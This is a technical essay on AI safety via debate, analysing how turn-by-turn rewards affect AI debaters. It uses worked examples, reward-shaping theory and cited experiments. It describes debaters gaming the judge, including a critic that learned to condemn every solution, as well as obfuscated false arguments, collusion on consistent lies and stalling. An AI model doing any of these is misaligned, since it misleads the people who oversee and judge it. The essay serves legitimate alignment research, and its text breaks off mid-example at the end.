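# Short-sighted persuasion and delayed refutations when AI debaters are rewarded turn by turn

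## How a debate is judged and why each turn is hard to reward

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training makes the winning behaviour more likely. The idea is that a person who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still be able to follow an argument about it once someone points it out. The paper illustrates this with the board game Go, where only a player about as strong as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can tell whether one of its moves is good. But if two copies of the program play on from that move to the end of the game, a novice can see who won by comparing the scores.

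Irving and colleagues base the reward on the *final verdict*, which is the judge's decision, or the probability the judge gives to each side, after the whole debate. A *per-turn reward* depends instead on the judge's reaction to a single statement. Per-turn rewards draw more feedback from the same debate, but whether they are harmless depends on why a final-verdict reward should favour honesty.

### The rules

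The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. Alice and Bob take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the answers and the statements and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each maximises its own probability of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". Both debaters choose what to argue for, so nobody assigns Alice a falsehood to defend, as might happen in a school debating contest. The arguing is only for training. Afterwards, the system can stop at step 2 and just answer. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) remark in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that many safety researchers miss this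 and think of debate as something done with finished models.

Recent experiments often use a lopsided version in which Alice proposes a solution and Bob criticises it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes one such experiment, in which Alice's reward from the verdict is r, the fraction of the judge's votes she receives, and Bob's is 1 − r. These rewards add up to one, so the game is constant-sum rather than zero-sum, but this doesn't change which strategies are best.

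### Why honesty should win

Irving and colleagues rest the method on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A refutation is a statement that shows the judge why an opponent's claim is wrong. Whether refuting is easier therefore depends on whether a debater can find the flaw and whether the judge will see it once the debater points it out. They regard this as an empirical matter, to be tested for each kind of judge and question.

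Getting from that claim to honest behaviour takes backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back to the opening. Take a debate of three turns. Alice opens with x₁, Bob objects with x₂, Alice replies with x₃, and J(x₁, x₂, x₃) is the probability that the judge, having heard all three, sides with Alice. Alice maximises J and Bob minimises it, so under best play the debate is worth this much to Alice:

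v = max over x₁ of [ min over x₂ of [ max over x₃ of J(x₁, x₂, x₃) ] ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice can open with a true answer or a false one.

- **Turn 3.** If Alice opened falsely and Bob named the real flaw, her best evasion leaves J at 0.2. If Bob raised something beside the point, she can deal with it, and J is 0.7. If she opened truthfully and Bob attacked with a spurious refutation, one that only seems to show an error, she exposes it and J is 0.9.
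- **Turn 2.** Bob anticipates these replies. Against the false opening he names the real flaw, because 0.2 is better for him than 0.7. Against the true opening he has nothing that brings J below 0.9.
- **Turn 1.** Alice compares 0.9 with 0.2 and opens with the truth.

This calculation does not include the judge's first impression. The *running opinion* b_t is the probability the judge gives to the first debater's side after turn t. The false answer may sound better at first, so b₁ might be 0.8 after the false opening and 0.6 after the true one. If the reward depends only on the final verdict, Alice gets nothing for the 0.8.

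After turn 3, Bob has no turn left to answer Alice's last statement, so we have to assume that the judge can assess it unaided. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debate to continue until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly.

The research group Arcadia Alignment carried out this induction on real model outputs in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin et al., 2026). For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A judge model scored the end of each branch, and the researchers worked backwards from those scores, weighting each side's choices towards the branches that scored best for it. Each question took 52,500 debater calls and cost about $500, and the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of turns.

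The induction is only arithmetic. It favors honesty because of the values 0.2 and 0.9, and with some other values it would favor lying. The central claim therefore has to supply both numbers.

The 0.2 holds only if Bob can find the flaw. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat as a central problem what they call obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, address a related weakness, which is that the 2018 analysis put no bound on the honest debater's computing power. They turn the central claim into a formal requirement on a protocol in which the judge gives one output, after the last round. If the statement is true, the honest debater must win with probability at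 least c, which is above one half, whatever the opponent does. If it is false, no opponent may get it accepted with probability above s, which is below one half. They prove that some protocols meet this requirement with an honest debater of realistic computing power, provided that the debaters can write out their reasoning in steps that a careful human could in principle have checked.

The 0.9 no longer holds if the judge falls for a spurious refutation and Alice cannot undo the damage. Wells and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Their plots come from a single random seed, though they report that other runs looked similar.

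Other results support the claim better. In the toy experiment of the 2018 paper, the judge is an image classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit, while the debaters see the whole image and take turns revealing pixels. When the pixels are random, the classifier is right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar choose the pixels, and the liar has to commit to a wrong digit beforehand, the honest player wins on 88.9% of images. But neither player can misreport a pixel, which rules out most ways of lying. With language models, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they defend what they already believed, and presents this as support for the claim. That support is modest, because the same models' arguments *against* their beliefs were rated higher for quality in pairwise comparisons,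 and because a model's prior belief can be false.

Kenton and colleagues used known correct answers to train two separate critics, one to say whether a solution was right and the other to persuade the judge to reach the right verdict. The first critic learned reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. Bob may therefore lose a debate even when he can tell that Alice is wrong.

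### What the zero-sum reward contributes

The induction also requires that Bob minimise exactly what Alice maximises. Because their goals are strictly opposed, the game has a well-defined value, each debater has a motive to expose every flaw, and neither can gain by cooperating.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a two-player zero-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. By a standard theorem, all Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoffs, so an answer's value under optimal play doesn't depend on which equilibrium training reaches. In games with other reward structures, different equilibria can have different payoffs, and optimal play may not determine a single result. Even when the value is well defined, optimal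 play may not favor the true answer. In Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, the debaters reveal one fact at a time, and a debate of N rounds guarantees the true answer only for questions that depend on at most N facts.

The motive to expose flaws matters because the judge cannot find them alone. Any gain for Alice in the judge's eyes is an equal loss for Bob, so Bob has reason to attack every weakness the judge would hold against her. It is not settled how much it helps to train Bob for this instead of prompting a fixed model to criticise. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment found almost the reverse, that a critic helped but optimising it added nothing beyond the margin of error. However, Arcadia Alignment selected among sampled arguments without training, and its result may reflect too little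 pressure on the proposer.

Alice's and Bob's rewards add up to a fixed total, so no bargain between them can raise both, even over a long series of debates in which they might otherwise trade favours. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but advised against it because the two could then settle on mutually consistent lies.

All of this comes from the rewards, so a designer can lose it by changing how the rewards are computed, even if the turn-taking, the judge and the models stay the same.

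### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday.

| Turn | Speaker | Statement | Judge now favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Alaska | Alaska |
| 2 | Bob | Bali | Bali, which sounds warmer |
| 3 | Alice | Your passport won't arrive in time for Bali | Alaska |
| 4 | Bob | An expedited passport takes only two weeks | Bali |

The judge's opinion changes with every statement, each time for a decent reason. After turn 2 Bali may seem obviously right, but only because the judge has forgotten about the passport. After turn 3 Alaska seems right, because the judge has never heard of the expedited service. A judge who stopped at turn 3 would have picked the wrong holiday, and one who stopped at turn 2 would have picked the right one by luck. The debate therefore ends when a debater resigns because they see no further statement that would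 change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels able to decide, because the judge can't know what is missing.

The example also shows that a good debate is narrow. Each statement answers the one before it, and neither debater lists the beaches of Bali or the summer temperatures in Alaska. If Alice had switched to proposing Hawaii at turn 3, she should have lost, because Bali would have remained the better of the two original answers.

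Swings like these are fine early in a debate, but they have to die down. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the verdict depends on where the debate happened to stop. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest testing for convergence by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements and checking whether it settles. In their proposal, experimenters use these opinions as a diagnostic, not to reward the debaters.

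### One verdict for many turns

Nobody can run the induction over every possible statement, so debate training approximates best play through *self-play*, in which one model argues both sides. Reinforcement learning updates the model from the results, making behaviour more likely the more reward follows it. As Alice improves, Bob's task gets harder, and vice versa. Sharing one model also keeps the sides about equally strong. The argument depends on this, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute.

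None of this guarantees that training reaches best play. Irving and colleagues know of no theory guaranteeing this, and they describe one way training could fail. Both debaters become honest and, without practice, forget how to expose lies, so the first to lie again wins. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on a related game and found that they drifted into degenerate strategies, even though the rewards were designed to follow the theory. They used a model of only one billion parameters and trained one of the two players to give accurate probabilities rather than to beat the other, so the result is stronger evidence about how hard equilibria are to learn than about the 2018 game.

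Each turn is hard to reward partly because a debate yields so little feedback. A win-or-lose verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it arrives after several paragraphs of argument. Kenton and colleagues get a more detailed score by asking the judge eight times and averaging, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75. But in their three-turn version, Alice's solution and her later rebuttal still receive the same verdict reward. If the solution was sound but the rebuttal was clumsy, and the judge sided with Bob, training discourages both.

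A reward that comes only at the end is called *sparse*, and working out which turns deserve the credit or blame for it is the problem of *credit assignment*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem for language models, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong call at its third step and dozens of correct ones afterwards, all of which get the same penalty. The problem gets harder as the number of turns grows, as *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also notes. Zhang's agents take from ten to more than a hundred turns, while a debate has perhaps two to six, so length makes the problem less severe for debaters.

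The value of a statement in a debate depends on how the opponent can answer it, and a judge weaker than both debaters is poorly placed to know that. Irving and colleagues use Go as an example: an amateur can tell who won a game but will struggle to say which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. They raise this problem as an objection to their own variant of debate, in which a new pair of debaters speaks at each step and the judge scores each pair separately. The variant has the advantage that new debaters have no reason to defend a predecessor's lie, but the judge has to grade the middle of an argument.

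Even with a sparse reward, a statement that helps its side will appear more often in wins than in losses over enough debates, and training will pick that up. But this takes many debates, and each one requires several long model outputs and a judgment, which makes rewarding individual turns appealing. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each turn when training models to manage another person's emotions in conversation. A simulator tracks the person's state, and each change in that state becomes a reward for the turn that produced it.

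Finer-grained rewards do not always help, even outside debate. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) studies tool-using agents whose results a program can check. It found that spreading the final reward evenly over all turns worked better than concentrating it on the turns that a rule of thumb marked as important. It also cites earlier work in which naive per-turn rewards made performance worse.

A debate designer would need to add little to try turn-by-turn rewards. The convergence test already has the judge give a numerical opinion after each statement, and a training program could use those numbers as rewards. But the score for each turn would then come from the judge both debaters are trying to persuade, unlike in a tool-use task, where the checking program has no opinion for the agent to influence.

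## Ways to reward a debater turn by turn

Suppose the judge in the holiday debate estimates the probability that Alice's side is right after every statement, starting at 0.5 before either side speaks. Alice's "Alaska" raises it to 0.7, Bob's "Bali" lowers it to 0.3, the passport problem raises it to 0.8, and the two-week expedited service lowers it to 0.4, so Bob wins narrowly. These numbers are invented, but they rise and fall in line with the original example.

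The designer has to turn the judge's running opinions, from b₀ = 0.5 to b₄ = 0.4, into rewards. One decision is what to measure. A *level reward* equals the judge's current belief in a debater's side, while a *change reward* equals the shift a turn causes in that belief. The other decision is whom to reward. The program can score both debaters after every turn, or it can use a *speaker-only reward*, which scores only the debater who has just spoken. These two decisions give four possible rules, and the final-verdict reward is a fifth.

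### Five rules, one debate

In this table, Σ means a sum over the turns named, and n is the number of turns, which is four here. Alice speaks on turns 1 and 3, and Bob on turns 2 and 4.

| Rule | Alice's formula | Bob's formula | Alice | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | bₙ | 1 − bₙ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Level, both paid | Σ bₜ, all turns | Σ (1 − bₜ), all turns | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
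| Level, speaker only | Σ bₜ, Alice's turns | Σ (1 − bₜ), Bob's turns | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Change, credited and charged | Σ (bₜ − bₜ₋₁), all turns | Σ (bₜ₋₁ − bₜ), all turns | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Change, speaker only | Σ (bₜ − bₜ₋₁), Alice's turns | Σ (bₜ₋₁ − bₜ), Bob's turns | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

**Final verdict.** Only the judge's final verdict determines the rewards, so swings in the judge's opinion during the debate don't affect them. The designer still has to choose whether the judge gives a decision or a probability. If the judge declares Bob the winner, Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1, instead of 0.4 and 0.6. Irving and colleagues see a drawback in using only a decision. A Go player who is behind can benefit from starting a large fight, because this raises the chance of winning even though it worsens the expected score. A losing debater might likewise look for a subtle argument that could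 turn out to matter, which would be useful, or might gamble on a lie. They suggest that the judge could instead give Alice any score a between −1 and 1, with Bob getting −a, so that a gamble that is bad on average lowers the gambler's expected reward.

Kenton and colleagues reward debaters with shares of the judge's votes, which has a similar effect. But they also subtract a penalty for overlong critiques and rebuttals, and a debater whose hidden reasoning is badly formatted gets −1 instead of its usual reward. These penalties don't raise the opponent's reward, so in practice even a final-verdict reward may be only roughly constant-sum.

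**Level, both rewarded.** Alice receives 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and Bob receives 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. Alice receives more even though she lost the debate, because this rule rewards each debater for the judge's average belief in their side, and Alice's average was 2.2 / 4 = 0.55.

**Level, speaker only.** Alice receives 0.7 and 0.8, the opinions right after her own statements, and Bob receives 0.7 and 0.6. Each debater is rewarded before the opponent has answered, which matters for the timing of refutations. Alice again receives more than Bob, the winner. The two totals no longer add up to a fixed amount. Their sum is 2.8 here but would be 2.0 if nobody had moved the judge from 0.5.

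**Rewarding gains and penalizing losses.** Alice's rewards are 0.2, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.4, for a total of −0.1. Bob's are the same with the signs reversed. Methods for training tool-using agents already do something similar. *AgentOPSD* (2026) keeps a running belief that starts at the success rate of a group of attempts at the task, and it adjusts each turn's credit according to how much the belief moved. However, that belief comes from comparing a teacher model with the model in training, and the agent isn't trying to persuade the teacher.

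**Change, speaker only.** Alice collects her two gains, 0.2 and 0.5, and never pays for Bob's replies. Bob collects 0.4 twice. The winner does earn more this time, and that is no accident, because Alice's total minus Bob's total always equals bₙ − b₀. But a debater maximises its own total and not its lead. Rearranging gives

Alice's total = (bₙ − b₀) + Bob's total.

So for any given verdict, Alice earns more when Bob earns more, and both earn more from a debate with large swings. If the judge had stayed at 0.5 until Bob's last statement and then gone to 0.4, the verdict would have been the same, but Alice would have earned nothing and Bob only 0.1.

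### A constant sum is not enough

When both debaters receive level rewards, their totals always add up to n. The game is therefore still constant-sum, but it is a different game from the original.

For example, suppose Alice's only real choice is her opening and she can foresee everything that follows. If she says "Alaska", the debate runs as before. If she opens more cautiously by conceding that Bali has better weather, the opinions are 0.55, 0.45, 0.6, 0.55.

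| Alice's opening | Final verdict for Alice | Sum of levels for Alice | Sum of levels for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.40 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| Cautious | 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.85 |

With a final-verdict reward she opens cautiously and wins, but with level rewards she opens boldly and loses, even though she has looked ahead to the end of the debate. Bob's interests are exactly opposed to hers under both rules, but level rewards make them compete over who is ahead for longer rather than over the final verdict.

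The trouble comes from the formula for the rewards, not from giving them early. The program could hold back all the level rewards and give the totals, 2.2 and 1.8, at the end, and a learner that adds up its rewards would make the same choices. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes, for agents in general, between a reward for the final outcome alone and a delayed reward that combines intermediate and final rewards. It notes that the combined reward gives the same return as rewarding the agent turn by turn.

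### Why the changes cancel

When the program credits each change to one debater and charges it to the other, Alice's total over the debate is

(b₁ − b₀) + (b₂ − b₁) + (b₃ − b₂) + … + (bₙ − bₙ₋₁) = bₙ − b₀.

Every opinion between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel (a telescoping sum). Alice's total is therefore bₙ − b₀, and Bob's is b₀ − bₙ. If the debaters can't affect b₀, maximising bₙ − b₀ means maximising bₙ, so backward induction gives the same moves as with a final-verdict reward. In the example, the bold opening is worth −0.1 to Alice and the cautious one +0.05, so she again chooses the cautious one.

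The proof fails if Alice can influence b₀. In the 2018 game, the debaters state their answers before they argue. If the program takes its first reading after the answers, Alice's choice of answer affects b₀, which gives her a reason to choose an implausible one. An answer that rises from 0.2 to 0.7 earns her 0.5, while one that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 earns only 0.3, even though it does better with the judge. Taking b₀ before the answers and counting the answers as turns removes the problem.

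The program also has to use the same reading of bₜ for the end of one turn and the start of the next, because a language model judge may give two different numbers if asked twice. Random differences only add noise, but if the judge tends to give higher numbers when the question comes in one form than in another, the middle terms don't fully cancel and every turn can add a consistent error to the total.

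### The same idea as reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers found this result long before anyone proposed debate. *Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal it would otherwise rarely reach, but badly chosen rewards can lead it away from that goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) recount an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on each lap. Speaker-only change rewards have the same defect because Alice is rewarded for moving the judge towards her but not penalised when Bob moves the judge back.

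Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which extras are safe. Attach a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s that the learner can be in, and for each step from s to s′ pay an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the learner's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step until it arrives. Adding extras of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of extra can lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the task.

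The proof compares the actions open to the learner in one state. Let Q(s, a) be the highest total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays perfectly from then on. Adding the extras changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action doesn't change.

In a debate, the state is the transcript so far. Let Alice's potential be bₜ while the debate is running and 0 once it is over, and let γ be 1. Her reward for each turn before the last is then bₜ − bₜ₋₁. For the last turn, she gets the verdict bₙ plus the shaping term 0 − bₙ₋₁, which equals bₙ − bₙ₋₁. These are the change rewards, so rewarding both debaters by changes is the same as rewarding them by the final verdict and shaping that reward with the running opinion.

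#### The final state

The 0 at the end matters more than it may seem to. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out the sum for a task that stops after N steps:

total with extras = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) does no harm because no action affects it, but the final potential depends on what the learner has done. In his example, one ending gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, while the other gives no reward and has potential 1,000. The learner prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops solves the problem.

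A debate designer could easily make this mistake by rewarding the verdict and also rewarding every change, including the last one in full. If the verdict is the probability bₙ, Alice's total is 2bₙ − b₀, and the mistake is harmless because doubling a reward doesn't alter what maximises it. If the verdict is a decision scored as 1 or 0, her total is that decision plus bₙ − b₀, so she may accept a slightly smaller chance of winning for a higher average probability.

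In a debate, this condition is nearly the only real restriction on per-turn rewards. No transcript occurs twice in the same debate, so with γ = 1 one can write any per-turn reward as a difference of potentials by letting the potential be the reward earned so far. Even level rewards fit this form, with Φ = b₁ + … + bₜ, but they fail the condition because Φ ends at different values in different debates, such as 2.2 in one and 2.15 in another.

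#### The discount factor

The γ in the formula has to be the one that the learner uses. If the program pays the plain change bₜ − bₜ₋₁ but the learner discounts the future, the middle terms no longer cancel, and Alice's discounted total becomes

γⁿ⁻¹bₙ − b₀ + (1 − γ)(b₁ + γb₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²bₙ₋₁).

The last part reintroduces the level reward with weight 1 − γ. It has little effect when γ is close to 1, but in the example Alice returns to the bold, losing opening once γ falls below about two thirds. Giving a reward of γbₜ − bₜ₋₁ on every turn before the last removes this part and leaves γⁿ⁻¹bₙ − b₀. Debates are short enough that a designer can usually avoid the issue by setting γ to 1.

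#### Two learners instead of one

The 1999 theorem covers a single learner in a fixed environment, but Bob is learning too. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends it to several learners. With the other players' strategies fixed, the extras lower all of a player's possible returns by the same amount, so its best replies don't change. The Nash equilibria therefore don't change either, however many players receive extras, so a designer could reward Alice by changes and Bob by the final verdict without affecting them.

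Alice and Bob need different potentials, bₜ for her and 1 − bₜ for him. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) covers this case. It allows each player its own potential, requires each potential to be zero at the end, and shows that extra rewards of any other form may change the equilibria of some game.

Devlin and Kudenko also ran an experiment showing that a potential can change which equilibrium agents reach, which the theorem does not rule out. In their game, one agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents earn 10 if they then choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without extra rewards, pairs of learners settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A helpful potential raised this to 100%. A misleading potential, which was highest for the mismatch, lowered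 it to 0%, but the agents then took the safe route, which is also an equilibrium. Only extra rewards that were not differences of a potential led them to the mismatch, which is not an equilibrium. Grześ later showed that the mismatch does become an equilibrium if the same game stops after two moves and the mismatch keeps a large potential at the end.

So shaping can change which equilibrium the learners reach, even though it can't create a new one. This is less worrying in debate than in a coordination game, because each side gets the same value in every equilibrium of a constant-sum game. But real training may stop well short of equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

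The judge may also change during training, for instance if developers retrain it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential can change while the agents are learning and need never converge. The program must compute each change in potential from the values the potential had when the agent reached the two states. For a debate, this means storing the judge's scores as the debate happens. If a newer judge rescored half of an old transcript, the intermediate scores would no longer cancel out.

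### Why the learner has to add up its rewards

The extra rewards cancel in the total, but any single reward can still be a poor guide to what to do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the steps on a path that leads back to its start can each earn a positive extra reward, although no policy can raise its total by going round.

A *myopic learner* maximises the reward of the present turn and ignores later ones. When Alice is about to speak, bₜ₋₁ is already fixed, so she maximises bₜ − bₜ₋₁ by maximising bₜ, as she would under a level reward. She also ignores any penalty the program will apply for Bob's next reply. All four per-turn rules therefore lead a myopic learner to the same choice, and they differ only for a learner that looks ahead.

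In the earlier calculation, the false opening first brought the judge to 0.8 but ended at 0.2 after best play, while the true opening first brought the judge to 0.6 and ended at 0.9 after best play.

| Opening | Change reward for the opening | Alice's total over the debate |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| True | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The program penalizes Alice for the false opening only later, when the opinion falls. A myopic learner adjusts each statement using only that turn's reward, so the later penalty does not discourage the false opening.

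In the theorem's terms, such a learner has γ = 0. The matching extra reward would be −Φ(s), which is the same whatever the learner does next and so gives it no guidance. Rewarding the learner with bₜ − bₜ₋₁ applies the extra reward for γ = 1 to a learner with γ = 0, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Whether a learner is myopic can depend on a small detail of the training code. If the code credits the words of turn t with only that turn's reward, it trains a myopic debater. If it credits them with the sum of that reward and all later ones, Alice's statement gets credit for bₙ − bₜ₋₁. Since bₜ₋₁ was settled before she spoke, her statement can again affect this credit only through the final verdict, bₙ.

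Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem of delayed credit with *TRACE*, a method for training search agents. It rewards each tool call by how much its result helps a fixed copy of the model predict the known correct answer. These rewards telescope, so an agent can't raise their total with redundant searches. But a search may only return a list of links, and the prediction improves a step later, when the agent opens the right one. One-step credit gives that search almost nothing, so TRACE gives each call a share of the progress over the next few steps, even though the rewards then no longer telescope exactly. It also keeps a separate reward for the final answer. TRACE relies on a known answer, which a debate judge doesn't have.

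A potential equal to the true value of each state, meaning what the learner will eventually earn from there under best play, would be safe even for a myopic learner. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy with this potential. The change in potential after a single move already accounts for everything that will follow. In a debate, the true value would be the verdict to expect if both sides argued as well as possible from that point on. A program can try to estimate it with rollouts, which play the debate on to its end. The running opinion is the judge's guess mid-debate, and it can be far from the true value. After the false opening, the running opinion is 0.8 and the true value is 0.2.

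### A new pair of debaters at every step

Irving and colleagues describe a variant of debate that brings in new debaters at each step, so no debater has later turns to consider. The judge reads the whole series of statements before deciding who won each pair. Aliceₖ, the first debater in the pair at step k, gets a reward of wₖ, which is 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses. Her opponent, Bobₖ, gets 1 − wₖ. Each step is a separate zero-sum contest, up to a constant.

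Change rewards lack the variant's main benefit, which is that nobody has to defend an earlier debater's lie. In the ordinary game, if Alice lied at step 2, her total reward from step 7 onwards still rises with the final opinion of her side. Admitting the lie may therefore reduce her reward, whereas a newcomer at step 7 in the variant can concede the point.

The judge in the variant also grades with hindsight, having seen a refutation made at turn 3 before deciding who won the earlier pair. A running opinion taken after turn 2 can't reflect that refutation.

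The drawback is that a statement in the middle of a debate is hard to grade, for the reason shown by the comparison with Go. An amateur who watches a single game between two professionals can make a fair guess at which is stronger. But to call move 60 a mistake, one has to know how the game would have gone after a better move, and that takes a player about as strong as the professionals. Similarly, a debater's statement may have been the best one available even though the opponent answered it well, or it may have conceded something that nobody noticed.

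Asking for a running opinion does not remove this difficulty. Any judge can say which side they think is right at the moment, but when the program turns the difference between two answers into credit for a statement, it is still using them to grade that statement. For example, Bob earned 0.4 for saying "Bali" because the judge had forgotten about passports.

The variant also has theoretical drawbacks. Irving and colleagues point out that solving a game with more than two players belongs to a larger complexity class than solving a two-player zero-sum game, and that the most impressive results from self-play have come from two-player zero-sum games. But the variant is at least as general as ordinary debate, since giving every Alice the same score turns it back into the two-player game. Irving and colleagues know of no natural way to turn ordinary debate into the variant, and they think the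 variant may prove the stronger model if someone can solve the problems of training and judging it.

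## Moves that convince the judge now and lose the debate later

Suppose Alice correctly claims that a short program sorts any list of numbers. The judge starts with a probability of 0.5 that she is right. If Alice opens by saying that the program has passed ten thousand tests, the judge goes up to 0.8. Bob replies that none of the test lists contained a repeated number, which is the case in dispute. The judge becomes suspicious and drops to 0.1. Alice has one statement left, and it brings the judge back up only to 0.2.

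Alice could also open with a dull, honest step by saying that each pass through the list puts the largest remaining number in its final place. The judge doesn't see where this is going, and his confidence in her drops to 0.45. It falls to 0.4 when Bob objects that one pass doesn't sort a list. Alice then points out that the program makes as many passes as there are numbers, and the judge's confidence rises to 0.9.

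These numbers are hypothetical. Alice defends the true answer with or without the flourish, unlike in the earlier example of a true and a false answer. She loses with the flourish because she used a turn on an argument that her opponent could refute.

A myopic learner picks the flourish, which earns 0.8 against the honest step's 0.45 with a level reward, and +0.3 against −0.05 with a change reward. Because the honest step's change reward is negative, training with that reward pushes Alice away from the step whenever she tries it. The next table shows what happens, under the rules that reward both debaters after every turn, if the training code also credits the opening with the rewards of later turns.

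| Turns credited to the opening | Change reward: flourish | Change reward: honest step | Level reward: flourish | Level reward: honest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1 to 3 | −0.30 | +0.40 | 1.10 | 1.75 |

With change rewards, Alice picks the honest step if she looks one extra turn ahead, because Bob's reply lowers her total reward by 0.7. With level rewards, she has to count all three turns, because the 0.8 from her first turn still outweighs her bad second turn. A learner that discounts later change rewards instead of ignoring them picks the honest step if its discount factor is above about 0.43. So moderate short-sightedness does no harm here, but it would if Bob replied several turns later.

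Even if Bob is as short-sighted as Alice, he can learn to refute her appeal to the tests, because his reply earns him 0.7 immediately. Self-play could then settle into a pattern where Alice cites the tests, Bob refutes her argument, and the judge rejects a true claim. After training, people may use the model without an opponent, in which case nobody would refute Alice's argument.

### Refutations that need a turn of preparation

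Myopic training can also teach Bob to avoid questions that would help him only later in the debate. Say Alice claims that a drug "works", and the judge is at 0.7 in her favour. Bob can complain that the claim is vague, which moves the judge to 0.6. Or he can ask whether she means that patients live longer or that they feel better, which looks like a concession and moves the judge to 0.75. But Alice then has to choose, and for either answer Bob can cite a trial that found no such effect, which moves the judge to 0.2.

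With change rewards, the complaint earns Bob 0.1 and the question lowers his reward by 0.05, so a myopic Bob learns to complain. More practice doesn't help, because even if he happens to ask the question and goes on to win, the training code credits the win to his last statement. He never learns to obtain an admission from Alice, though he may become very good at exploiting one she volunteers.

The same difficulty arises even in Kovařík and Carey's model, where the judge updates on each revealed fact exactly as probability theory requires. In one of their constructions, the dishonest debater can reveal a fact that points to an unlikely problem with the true answer, and the judge's belief in that answer immediately drops to zero. The problem has a fix, but showing it takes k further facts, and the fix remains so improbable that the judge's belief stays at zero until the last one is revealed.

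Kovařík and Carey use this to show how a dishonest debater can stall until the judge runs out of patience. Per-turn rewards would add another problem, because the dishonest debater would be rewarded immediately for the whole drop, while the honest one would get nothing for the first k − 1 facts of the answer. A myopic honest debater would therefore have no more reason to start the answer than to say something irrelevant.

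### Debates that swing with every fact

Kovařík and Carey also describe debates whose outcome stays open until the end. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and the debaters can reveal one switch per turn. If every switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge's estimate stays at exactly 0.5 until the last switch is revealed, because that switch could still change the answer. A change reward would be zero for every switch but the last, although the judge needs all of them.

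The judge behaves quite differently if each switch is probably off. Say there are four switches, each on with probability 0.05, and all four are in fact on. Alice argues for "odd" and Bob, correctly, for "even". If each debater reveals a switch on their turn, the judge's belief in "odd" changes as follows.

| Switches revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in "odd" | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |

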